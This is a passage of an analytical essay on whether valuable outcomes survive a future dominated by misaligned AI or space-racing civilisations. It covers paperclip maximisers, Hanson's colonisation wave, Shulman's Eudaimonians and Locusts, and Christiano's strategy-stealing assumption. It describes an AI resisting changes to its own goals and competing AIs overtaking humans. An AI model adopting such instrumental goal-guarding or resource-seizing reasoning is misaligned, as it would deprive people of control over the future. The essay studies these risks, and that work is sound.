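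The agent will also look for more efficient ways to do the research it still needs. If its early scientists are curious minds that love their work, and a mindless search procedure can get the same results with less energy, the agent will replace the scientists with that procedure, just as the parent replaced the security guard with an alarm.

Near the end, the agent has no more use for its telescopes or its records of alien life, so it recycles them. Then it dismantles the mines and most of the factories, and finally as much of its own hardware as it can spare. This leaves a vast number of paperclips and perhaps a few small machines that could not convert themselves.

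In the accounting model, let w be the share of the agent's resources that it spends on means, with d still the value of those means per unit of resource. The paperclips are worthless, so the value of the future is w·d. If w is 0.1 and d is 0.05, that value is 0.005. Even if the means were as valuable as the best possible use of resources (d = 1), it would be only 0.1.

An optimist could object that this counts only metal. A finished paperclip uses no energy, so all the energy the agent uses goes into means, and if energy is what matters, w is close to 1. Some goals also leave far more resources for means than others do. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, then build more equipment to check the count. If using resources had no downside for it, it might keep checking forever, becoming very slightly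 more certain each time, and nearly all its resources would go into means.

These are good reasons to think that w could be high, but they give no reason to think that d is. An agent that chooses the most efficient way to mine, calculate or count has no reason to choose a way that is good in itself. The most efficient means would push d above one half only by coincidence. Whether the minds doing the work were conscious and happy would greatly affect d, but the agent would be indifferent to this unless it affected their work.

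By-products contribute the most on a bounded view that counts value over the whole of history. If the period of expansion contained as much happy life as one common-sense utopia, the future would score 0.5 on the scale used earlier, even if the agent later turned everyone into paperclips. This would require the agent to need happy workers long enough for that much happy life to occur.

### Humans kept for the record

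timtyler plausibly suggests that an agent might preserve some humans for the historical record for instrumental reasons. An agent that expected to meet other civilisations would want to know how evolved creatures think and fight, and we would be its best-documented example. It might also keep some humans alive because it expected to meet someone who would pay for them.

An agent that owned billions of galaxies would lose only a minute fraction of its wealth by sparing us, but a maximiser would compare that loss with the benefit, not with its total wealth. About a third of the Earth's mass is iron, enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips of one gram each. A paperclip maximiser would spare the planet only if the information it could get from us were worth more than that many paperclips.

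The agent could also keep a record of us without keeping anyone alive. A human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and the agent could scan brains, copy libraries and freeze tissue samples. It might keep a breeding population if it thought it had missed something, but it would lose that reason for keeping us once it had learned everything that could affect its decisions.

If it kept ten thousand people living as well as the inhabitants of common-sense utopia, they would be one ten-millionth of the utopia's population and would score about one ten-millionth on the bounded scale. Ten billion such people would score only about 0.09. On a linear view, both scores would be far smaller.

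There is no reason to expect the people to live that well either. A historian studying famine or war might learn more from people suffering from them. An agent that wanted to understand our history might also simulate it, which could produce a great deal of misery if the simulated people were conscious.

A better hope is that the agent cares about us a little for our own sake. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want power, but not strongly enough to seek our extinction. If sparing the Earth requires giving up almost nothing, a very slight concern for us might be enough. But that concern would be a final goal, not a result of instrumental reasoning.

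### Goals too stupid to keep

Goertzel would reject the paperclip story. He countered Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with an "interdependency thesis", arguing that in practice intelligence and final goals depend on each other in complicated ways, so systems at different levels of intelligence are likely to have different kinds of goals. Calculating pi, he argued, is a simple task that doesn't need a superintelligence, so a superintelligence built to do it and connected to the real world would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic. He had suggested a mechanism earlier in the debate: pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems will rely partly on other processes, which may cause their goals to drift.

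One commenter thought pi a terrible example because many people have happily devoted years to it. They look for patterns in its digits, prove theorems about it, invent faster algorithms and build supercomputers, which depend on many branches of science. This shows that an intelligent being can be obsessed with pi. It is weaker evidence that pursuing pi would produce rich by-products whatever the agent, because these people also enjoy mathematics and one another's company. A machine whose only goal was more digits would have no reason to value either for its own sake.

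Goertzel is probably right that the goals of real AI systems will not be a random sample of all possible goals. People will build these systems for particular purposes, and he hoped to raise his own in a caring way. If that works, however, the good result will come from how people raised the system, which is a kind of steering. Drift alone doesn't help, because a goal can drift away from paperclips without getting any better.

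### Knowledge and achievement for their own sake

Another reply to the pessimistic conclusion is that the by-products are worth more than they seem. Some philosophers hold that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, whether or not anyone enjoys them. On this view, an agent that discovered the fundamental laws of physics and rebuilt a galaxy would have done something of great value, even if its only final goal was to make paperclips.

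This is the most direct defence of a high d, and it is strongest if the value of knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to resources. A complete theory of physics might fit in one library, and a thousand copies of that library would hardly be better than one. If understanding the universe were most of what mattered, almost any superintelligence with a sufficiently ambitious goal might achieve that understanding.

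But a paperclip maximiser would seek only knowledge that helps it make paperclips. It might understand iron perfectly and learn nothing about music. The view also has to count information stored in a machine as knowledge in the sense that matters, though many people who value understanding mean understanding by a mind to which things make sense. If an achievement is valuable because it serves a worthwhile end, making paperclips doesn't qualify. If it is valuable because it is difficult, an efficient agent will keep destroying the source of value by making everything as easy as it can.

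### Would a rational agent discover what is good?

The most optimistic view comes from moral realists who expect sufficiently rational agents to discover objective moral facts and act on them. If they are right, moral knowledge would be the most valuable by-product of instrumental reasoning. A paperclip maximiser that improved its mind to build better factories might come to understand that suffering is bad, and it would then have a reason to prevent suffering that didn't depend on paperclips.

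For this to happen, the agent has to be able to find the moral facts, it has to be moved by them, and the new motive has to be stronger than its old one. David Hume denied the second step, holding that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom points out that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override them. It might also be possible to build a powerful planning system with nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, and a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

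A paperclip-making agent that foresaw its own conversion to moral goals might try to prevent it, since it would make fewer paperclips afterwards. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the agent could let the conversion happen without violating instrumental rationality, but it could also let itself come to care only about staples. Freedom to change its goals therefore makes moral improvement possible, but no more likely than other changes.

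A richer kind of rationality, one that includes sensitivity to what is worth wanting as well as skill with means, would make it more likely. Perhaps minds that become very good at physics also tend to acquire this sensitivity, though we can't infer that from their skill at physics. If they do, the resulting good will come from agents who want good things, so in the accounting model it will raise s, the share of resources held by agents with valuable final goals, and not d.

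## Racing for space and burning resources

A paperclip maximiser with no rivals can use each star system whenever it likes. If it has a rival, it may lose whatever it doesn't reach first, so it has reason to use up resources on speed instead of making them into paperclips. An agent that wants to fill star systems with happy people has the same reason to hurry. Nearly all the resources anyone could ever use are in space, so if a race to settle it consumed most of them, u would be small and the winners' aims would hardly matter.

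### Hanson's colonisation wave

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how such a race might go. He wanted to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations, although some could have been expanding for billions of years. In his model, stars are "oases" in nearly empty space. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds.

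A colony chooses how long to stay, and how fast, how far and how well protected its seeds will be. If it stays longer, it gathers more resources and can launch more seeds, but they leave later. Faster or tougher seeds cost more each. Longer flights mean fewer stops, but dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy more seeds on the way. Let R be the resources a colony has gathered at launch, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. The expected number of survivors per colony is then:

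G = R / (C·A)

As an invented example of what selection rewards, suppose that every flight covers 10 light-years in 20 years. One group stays 20 years at each star, and two of each colony's seeds survive, so it advances 10 light-years every 40 years. A second group leaves after 16 years with fewer resources. Only 1.2 of its seeds survive on average, but it advances 10 light-years every 36 years. After 3,600 years, the second group is 1,000 light-years out and the first is 900. The second group also has plenty of descendants, since 1.2^100 is more than 80 million. It therefore gets the first choice of oases.

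A third group that left even sooner could overtake the second in the same way. This overtaking stops only when colonies at the frontier have no surplus left to trade for speed, that is, when G is exactly 1. A frontier colony might then launch a million seeds, of which one, on average, founds a new colony. The colony has used everything it gathered to move the frontier forward by one step.

A frontier colony could put extreme amounts of resources into making its seeds tougher. Suppose the risk per light-year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives the flight. Halving the risk raises the odds to their square root, one in a million. The colony could then send a million tougher seeds instead of a trillion plain ones and do equally well, even if each tougher seed took a million times the resources to make.

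Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so what happens there matters more. Hanson assumes that colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that selection gave their ancestors. He writes the value U of landing at a particular place and time as

U = G·Q·U′

where Q is the chance that a surviving seed finds a free oasis and U′ is the value of landing where the seeds are going. Colonists choose whatever makes this product largest. Resources count only through the seeds they pay for, and the equation has no term for anything a colony might enjoy or build for its own sake.

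As free oases become scarce, colonists stay longer at each stop, settle for poorer oases and put more resources into finding out which ones are free. But they are still trying to catch up. If launching the main batch of seeds slows growth at an oasis, the remaining colonists want to leave as soon as they can.

### What the wave leaves behind

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists have no use for resources that would take too long to turn into seeds. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, might be too slow to be worthwhile. So the wave could pass through a region and leave most of its starlight, gas and dust unused. Hanson thinks this could fit what astronomers see. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars that found local matter intercepted less than 1 per cent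 of each star's light.

In this model, burning the commons leaves some resources unburned, and u could still be high if somebody with other plans used them. Hanson allows for slower waves of settlers who can live on what the first wave rejected. A second wave that started from the same place and travelled at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. A correspondent suggested in an email discussion of the paper that mutant colonists would settle down behind the pioneers. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it, and he was unsure how much such colonists would mutate.

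This hope is modest because later settlers might have good aims but might also race one another for the slower-growing resources, and nothing in the model makes them kinder than the pioneers.

The model also depends on several strong assumptions. Colonists' values must vary or mutate enough, and colonies must be free enough to act on them, for selection to operate. The wave must have travelled long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nothing travels faster than light, and he ignores differences in the resources needed to defend a settled system.

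Above all, nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever lands first gets them. Hanson argued in the email discussion that because the colonists at the front are already moving at the fastest speed they can sustain, the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead illegally grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, another participant, replied that if whole regions kept order internally, the pressure for speed would apply only at their borders and the interiors might survive. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but thought it would take a model to be sure. Ten years later, Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

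### Eudaimonians against Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman accepted that civilisations might race for space but argued that good aims are almost no disadvantage in such a race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and the welfare they produce is low or negative.

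Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can race at nearly full speed, as the Locusts do, until the most distant galaxies have been claimed or are out of reach, and only then turn their resources to welfare. If they stopped at each star to build a good society, they would lose the race.

Their probes must carry the instruction to do this, but any probe that can cross intergalactic space and copy itself already needs an artificial intelligence, detailed star maps and a huge engineering library. Shulman guesses that these might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion. The storage may be a tiny part of the probe, which also needs engines, shielding and construction equipment, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would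 be 0.01 light-years behind, less than a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Shulman expects luck to matter much more than this, because distances between stars vary, meteorites hit only some probes, and a supernova might irradiate a whole group of probes.

He also argues that Hanson's kind of burning is most useful when it uses the fewest resources. Early in the race, a probe that gets ahead can have an enormous number of descendants, so it may be worth sacrificing a few star systems to speed it up. The Eudaimonians would do this too, because they would end up with more resources for happy lives. Locusts left behind the frontier would burn much more. They might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up, or dismantle clusters of galaxies for telescopes that could help the leaders go slightly faster. As the universe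 fills up, such projects achieve less and less. The Eudaimonians would stop them early, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

### When a small lag becomes a large loss

The penalty of one part in a trillion is a guess about machines that nobody has built, so larger penalties are worth considering. A civilisation that is 1 per cent slower falls 100 million light-years behind over a distance of 10 billion light-years. If nobody opposes it, it loses little, because it still reaches 99 per cent of the distance in every direction and therefore about 97 per cent of the volume (0.99 cubed is 0.97). This calculation treats space as static.

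With a rival nearby, the loss is far greater, because the Eudaimonians get only the places they reach first. If they are slower by a fraction p and the Locusts start D light-years away, these places form a ball with a radius of roughly D/(2p) light-years. With a speed penalty of 1 per cent and a distance of 10 light-years, the radius is about 500 light-years, so the Eudaimonians wouldn't get even most of their own galaxy.

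The table applies this geometry to a region 10 billion light-years in radius. It assumes that both sides launch at the same time, travel in straight lines at constant speed and have equal luck.

| Speed penalty | Lag at the edge | Volume reached with no rival | Volume reached first, with Locusts 10 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | nearly 100% | just under 50% |
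| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | nearly 100% | 12.5% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light-years | nearly 100% | about one part in 8 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million light-years | 97% | about one part in 10²² |

The outcome depends on the lag relative to the distance between the starting points. If the Locusts began a billion light-years away, the ball for a 1 per cent penalty would have a radius of about 50 billion light-years, larger than the whole region, and the Eudaimonians would lose little. Luck would also reduce the Eudaimonians' loss in the second row. If chance delays often amounted to a century, a lag of ten years would leave the two sides with nearly even odds at each distant star, but ordinary luck could not make up a lag of 100 million years.

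This is why cosmic expansion is so important to Shulman's argument. In an endless static universe, even a penalty of one part in a trillion would eventually be ruinous. The Eudaimonians would hold a ball about 5 trillion light-years in radius, and the Locusts would have everything beyond it. But distant galaxies are receding from us at an increasing rate, so even light that leaves today will never reach most of them. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how quickly a technologically mature civilisation could settle the universe. In *Space races* (2018), he calculates that even at the speed of light it could reach only about 4.7 billion parsecs, or roughly 15 billion light-years. The race would therefore end long before a lag of one part in a trillion had any noticeable effect.

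The expansion of the universe puts slower probes at a further disadvantage, because a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light reaches only 1.24 billion parsecs, or 2.31 billion if it stops every billion years to refuel and accelerate again. These distances enclose less than 2 per cent and about 12 per cent, respectively, of the volume that light could reach. So an unopposed civilisation loses little if it is 1 per cent slower, but a great deal if it is 50 per cent slower.

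### Stopping to think

Good aims might delay launch as well as slow expansion afterwards. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about competition warned that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect more first.

The same geometry suggests that this is a bigger danger than the weight of the instructions. Suppose both civilisations travel at almost the speed of light and start 10 light-years apart, but the Eudaimonians launch five years later because they are still debating what a good life is. Their share of the distant universe falls from half to about a quarter. If they debate for much more than ten years, the Locusts will arrive before they finish.

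A latecomer surrounded by rivals' settlements could also find it harder to leave. A contributor to *To reduce astronomical waste* points out that the rivals might refuse to let its probes through, or interfere with its launches.

Waiting before launch can sometimes mean arriving sooner. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a wait of about a year, so it can be rational to wait for better engines. It can also be rational to gather resources nearby first. In one of his examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources travels 200 light-years at 0.83 times the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group that can reach only 0.55 times the speed of light would need 361 years. But if it first settles nearby systems and pools their resources, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to spend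 between seven and forty years gathering resources. The richer group loses only because it doesn't gather more resources before leaving.

Unlike a debate about ethics, though, delays of this kind help a civilisation go faster. Shulman's proposal contains a partial answer. The probes could carry an instruction to obey orders sent later, behind the frontier, instead of a finished description of the good. The Eudaimonians could then launch at once and think about ethics for the next billion years. But somebody else might learn to forge the orders, or the people who send them might come to want something worse.

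### What burning buys

In Carlsmith's version of the race, the Locusts have a different advantage. They might burn most of each galaxy they reach to get to the next one 1 per cent sooner. The Eudaimonians want to keep the galaxies, so they can't copy this without destroying what they came for. A paperclip maximiser would also prefer to keep them and might agree to a truce, but the Locusts would not, because they like burning galaxies. Carlsmith treats the size of the advantage as an open question about physics.

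Sandberg's equations suggest that additional energy soon buys very little speed. Suppose a group can turn matter into energy perfectly, keeps a fraction f of its mass as probes and uses the rest to launch them. With c as the speed of light, their speed is:

v = c·√(1 − f²)

If a tenth of the mass is probes and the rest is fuel, the probes travel at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light. If only a hundredth is probes, they reach 99.995 per cent. Going that half a per cent faster takes about eleven times as much fuel per kilogram of probe.

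Probes also have to survive the trip. At these speeds a grain of dust explodes on impact, and thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of high-energy protons. Sandberg expects heating and radiation damage to become a problem for ordinary materials somewhere above 90 per cent of the speed of light. Heavier shielding would help up to a point. If there is a practical speed limit, and civilisations with good aims can spare the resources to reach it, the Locusts gain no speed by burning more resources.

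Sandberg concludes that powering a high-speed expansion would use only a very small part of the resources it opened up. He estimates that one solar system's resources could send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every reachable star at about 96 per cent of the speed of light.

Sandberg makes an exception for rivals who are already at the speed limit. They can't go any faster, but they can launch more probes and hope that one arrives first, or that the other side's breaks down. Each extra probe adds a chance of winning, so a group can put any amount of resources into them. He also warns that groups which lose contact before agreeing on rules could still waste a great deal.

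Half a per cent of extra speed could decide nearly everything between close neighbours, as the table shows. The best defence is Shulman's point about timing, which a rough calculation supports. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the first tenth of the distance contains only a thousandth of the volume, and the first half contains an eighth.

Suppose the Eudaimonians burn everything they hold until both sides have covered half the distance, and then stop. The Locusts keep burning and travel 1 per cent faster from then on. That advantage would have ruined the Eudaimonians at the start, but by the halfway point they are far ahead on their own side. The Locusts take only a strip along the border, less than six degrees wide at the outer edge. The Eudaimonians end up with about 41 per cent of the total volume intact, compared with 50 per cent if neither side had burned anything or gained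 an advantage.

An even split also depends on the two sides starting some distance apart. If two groups leave the same solar system at the same time and can see each other's plans, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources takes everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group can gain something only if it surprises its rival, if a speed limit leaves the order of arrival to chance, or if its rival neglects some targets. So in a race that began on Earth, who was richer at the start would matter a great deal.

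### Keeping to the plan

In a comment on Shulman's argument, Hanson said the plan could work for a group that controlled a large part of the initial frontier. But he said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control, because the group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use its systems only after they had fallen too far behind to make a difference. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

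He is right that machines needn't get bored or tempted, but they might still change by accident. If one Eudaimonian probe in a million lost the instruction to stop racing, its descendants could behave like Locusts and eventually take over the frontier. Living things face this problem because copying DNA introduces errors in every generation. Digital machines can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any that disagree. If each of three copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two were wrong there would be about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority would be about one in 10¹⁷.

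The number of generations also matters, because each one gives selection another chance to act. Hanson's colonists spread outwards through a long series of stops. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg describe a much shorter process. A civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to launch probes at every reachable galaxy, and each probe then launches more at the stars around it. With so few generations, even a frequent mutation would have little time to spread.

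These are good replies to the worry that Eudaimonian probes would turn into Locusts by accident, but they don't address Locusts that somebody built on purpose. Reliable copying preserves those Locusts' aims just as well. It also preserves any mistake the Eudaimonians made when they wrote down what they wanted. And a probe clever enough to solve unfamiliar problems might change its aims through learning, and error correction wouldn't detect that change as damage.

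One commenter doubted that anyone would build Eudaimonian probes, since happy lives in distant galaxies wouldn't benefit the builders. Shulman thought it would be harder to attract support for Locusts, because a first launch needs a huge amount of resources and few people would support a machine that only makes more of itself. Probes with a worthwhile purpose could also provide their sponsors with defence, scientific information and, from nearby systems, materials. This is plausible for the first launch, but a small group might eventually have the resources to launch probes without anyone else's support.

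### Suffering in the probes

The same commenter worried that the race could contain an enormous amount of suffering before the first happy colony exists, if the probes are conscious and running out of energy between stars feels like starving to death. Nearly all the seeds fail in Hanson's model, which makes this worry more serious.

Shulman replied that even if the control programs were about as miserable as they could be, their suffering would be small compared with the welfare that followed. A probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, and mines and factories do little computing for their size. The happy societies would devote their resources to minds and run them in better conditions, including lower temperatures. The commenter largely accepted this and admitted to having perhaps been too pessimistic.

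The reply works if happiness can outweigh suffering and value is linear in resources. It fails on the bounded view that scores good and bad separately, because there one star system's worth of bad things can spoil a civilisation that fills the reachable universe. A race for some 10²² stars might easily produce that much suffering if its machines could suffer at all. The reply also assumes that the Eudaimonians build their societies. If Locusts win, the probes and factories may be the only minds, in which case their experience determines d.

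### Holding on to what they settle

Racing like Locusts is no use to the Eudaimonians if Locusts can take their systems once they stop racing and settle. Shulman pointed out that interstellar distances make attacks difficult. He conceded that the need for defence might interfere with very long plans, such as saving a star's energy for trillions of years to run more computation in a colder universe. But the settlers could at least use their resources quickly, before anyone took them.

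This fallback may lose much more value than it seems to. Sandberg refers to an argument that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. If that figure is even roughly right, a civilisation too insecure to wait would lose nearly everything on a linear view, even if it owned half the universe. On a bounded view, its early societies could still be enough to make the future very good.

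Sandberg's calculations assume that nobody can take a system from its owner. He reasons that the owner could threaten to destroy the system's resources, in which case an invader who wanted them would have spent its own for nothing. The threat is less convincing against Locusts. If they are happy for anyone to consume resources, burning the system gives them part of what they wanted.

The wider case for defence depends on technology that nobody can test yet. One optimist, commenting under Carlsmith's talk, thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence would be easier than attack in most respects, and concluded that letting Locusts compete without restraint might lose about 20 per cent of the value in expectation. The commenter reasoned that things in space are far apart and hard to reach in time, so whoever arrives first can protect a system with a small fraction of its resources, unless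 an attacker is willing to use far more. The commenter added that serious precautions would be needed wherever defence was weak or its strength was uncertain.

The step from 80 per cent to a 20 per cent loss assumes that the future loses nothing if defence is strong and everything if defence is weak. This may be too pessimistic about weak defence, since Locusts might not win every war. But it also ignores the territory Locusts reach first, which a strong defence would help them keep. If they and the Eudaimonians each settled half the universe, and Locust territory was worthless, half the value would be gone even if nobody lost a battle. A loss of only 20 per cent therefore requires civilisations with good aims to hold nearly all the frontier from the start.

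## Which aims survive competition

A race for space affects only how much each rival gets, not what the rivals aim for. Over longer periods, competition can also change which aims exist. Some aims spread because the agents who hold them gather more resources, leave more successors or win more converts, while other aims die out. In the accounting model, this changes s, the share of the remaining resources held by agents whose final goals are valuable.

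Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that natural selection seems to favour selfishness mainly because it has acted on creatures that plan badly. His argument challenges the common fear that s must fall towards zero because an agent can't use the same resources both to be good and to win.

### Why animals need a drive to expand

Rabbits multiply because they have urges to eat, mate and flee, not because they have worked out that a larger population would serve some distant purpose. Christiano pointed out that animals rarely reason back from a distant outcome to what they should do now. Selection can therefore make them expand only by giving them urges that lead to expansion fairly directly.

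He saw the same pattern in organisations. A company that values growth for its own sake grows easily. A charity might cure more people in the end if it first spent thirty years building up its funds, but organisations struggle to do this without compromising their original purpose.

Poor copying makes long-range aims even harder to sustain. Children form their own values, whatever their parents wanted. To last, a foundation has to hire new staff, and its aims gradually drift towards what those recruits care about. Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, which long-range aims have not done.

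Christiano expected machines to remove both limits. An agent that wants a universe of happy people and can plan far ahead will gather resources first, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, or join with others to stop its rivals. If it can also build successors that share its aims exactly, selection will not favour a rival that wants to fill the universe with copies of itself, because both aims lead to the same behaviour.

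This applies only to aims that concern the distant future. Someone who wants a pleasant life now has no reason to give it up for later influence, so Christiano expected selection to keep favouring patience. Patient investors end up richer, people who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it, and some politicians will give up victories today to shape the government of the next century. After a thousand years, the most influential people would be those who had cared about what would happen by then. Christiano thought these long-range aims resemble people's stated moral views more than their everyday selfishness, so he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

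His optimism had limits, since he guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term aims, with successful bargaining, would be worse than his own aims by perhaps a factor of ten. That is far better than losing everything, but a tenth of the best future's value is well short of "most". He also suspected that deliberate altruists would produce most of the value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of resources. If so, everyone else would produce less than about a hundredth as much value per unit of resources, as a by-product of pursuing other aims.

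### Copying a rival's strategy

The same thinking lies behind the assumption Carlsmith borrowed from Christiano, who stated it for humans competing with AI systems that don't share their aims. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he supposed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for, as with money.

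The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it themselves, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The argument requires that both players have the same moves available and that one player's gain is the other's loss.

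Real rivals may not be so evenly matched. Humans need AI that is as capable as the competition and works for them. Christiano had in mind an AI instructed to gain influence and keep its users in control of it, rather than one instructed to start a car company. Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to use it, and that an AI that defers to its users' mistakes will lose to one without users. Christiano answered that the AI should follow what its users would prefer on reflection, but they did not settle how the AI would learn what that was.

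The humans also have to care enough about the long run. Christiano allowed that if they care less than the AIs do, the AIs get a one-time advantage, after which the two sides compete on equal terms. Wei Dai thought this too glib, because a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Suppose humans and AIs each hold half of all resources, but the humans devote only a tenth of theirs to the distant future and the AIs devote everything. The humans then have one eleventh of the long-run influence, and competing on equal terms from then on won't win back the share they lost.

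Agents who plan perfectly may still be unable to copy each other if one of them cares more about avoiding disaster. A small game from an online argument about the assumption shows how. Two players compete, and at most one can win. The cautious player scores 3 if she wins, 2 if her rival wins and 0 if both lose. The reckless player scores 3 if he wins and 0 otherwise. She moves first, and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning but otherwise makes both of them lose. If she passes, he gets the same options, and if he passes too, a coin toss decides the winner.

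He would press the button, because pressing it is worth 60 per cent of 3, or 1.8, and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. So if she passes, she can expect 60 per cent of 2, or 1.2. Pressing the button herself is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders. Both players have the same button with the same odds, but he gains more from being willing to use it, because ruin is no worse for him than defeat. An agent that wants the future to go well is likely to be in her position.

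Defenders of the assumption can reply that agents who mostly want resources in the distant future are in a nearly zero-sum contest. This reply is reasonable if no agent can destroy what the others own, but it fails if an agent with little to lose can threaten everyone.

### What markets select for

Economists have studied selection for patience with much more precision. Take an investor whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they spend, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Let b be how much they value satisfaction one period from now compared with the same satisfaction today. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that such an investor spends a fraction 1 − b of their wealth each period and invests the rest. If everyone earns the same return R, wealth W grows as follows:

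W(t + 1) = b·R·W(t)

If two investors start with equal wealth, the ratio of their wealth after t periods is (b₁/b₂)^t, because the return cancels out. If b is 0.99 for the first and 0.98 for the second, the first has just under 3 times as much wealth after 100 periods, about 160 times as much after 500 and nearly 26,000 times as much after 1,000, without either taking anything from the other.

Beliefs matter as well, because traders who misjudge the odds lose money to those who don't. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

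index = ln b − Σ p·ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of an event, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all the events that could happen next. The second term is a penalty for being wrong, and it is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right. In the long run, a trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

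A patient trader can outlast one whose beliefs are more accurate. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. The first has b at 0.99 and believes that heads has a 55 per cent chance, so her index is about −0.015. The second knows the true odds but has b at 0.98, so his index is about −0.020. She survives and he vanishes because her index is higher. If she had put the chance of heads at 60 per cent, her index would have been about −0.030 and she would have vanished instead.

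The index leaves out attitudes to risk, though they mattered in an older model by the same economists. Coury and Sciubba (2009) recount in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that traders in that model all saved at the same rate, and that those with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs drove out everybody else. The result changes when traders also choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives in any economy where nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

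These models support Christiano's argument because nothing in them depends on what the traders buy. A trader who spends her money on hospitals should do as well as an equally patient and well-informed trader who spends his on yachts.

However, the theorem requires complete markets, where traders can buy a contract on any possible event that pays out if the event occurs. Coury and Sciubba construct an economy with two traders, one with accurate beliefs and one who is both mistaken and less patient. The mistaken trader survives and her errors continue to affect prices, because the accurate trader could take her wealth only by betting against those errors, and the market offers too few bets. Nobody today can trade contracts on most of what might happen in a million years, so impatient and mistaken agents may last much longer than the theorem suggests.

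The theorem also depends on total resources staying within a limit, or at least not growing too fast. Suppose they grow by 3 per cent a period and investors with b at 0.99 own nearly everything. The wealth of an investor with b at 0.98 still grows by about 2 per cent a period, so she can spend more each period even as her share falls towards zero. On a linear view her aims eventually count for almost nothing, but on a bounded view her tiny share of a huge economy could be enough.

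### Waiting to spend

Selection for patience may preserve good aims, but it also delays their fulfilment. The investor with b at 0.99 spends 1 per cent of her wealth each period on what she wants for its own sake. An investor with b at 0.999 spends only 0.1 per cent, and after 1,000 periods he is about 8,500 times as rich as she is. Anyone who saves less than everything eventually falls behind someone who saves more, until the richest agents resemble the baker who wants only more bakeries.

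This does little harm if investment opportunities run out, as they will once the reachable universe is settled. An agent can then follow the Eudaimonians' plan and start spending only at the end. In the accounting model, u could still be high, because most of the resources would remain then.

If the opportunities never ran out, patience would be self-defeating. For an agent that cared equally about all times and could always create two happy lives tomorrow instead of one today, each delay would be rational, so it would never create any.

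In an intermediate case, the rivals have filled the universe but still threaten one another. Anyone who starts converting star systems into homes for happy people has fewer resources left for defence, so good aims might survive for ever without anyone being able to act on them. Then s is high but u is low, so their product is still small.

### How good aims could fall behind

Christiano's argument depends on good aims not being a handicap in other ways, and Carlsmith lists many possible handicaps. Their effect depends greatly on whether the loss happens once or continues. If two sides start equal and the side with good aims loses half its resources, its share falls from a half to a third and stays there. If it instead grows 1 per cent more slowly in every period, its share is about 0.65 per cent after 500 periods and still falling.

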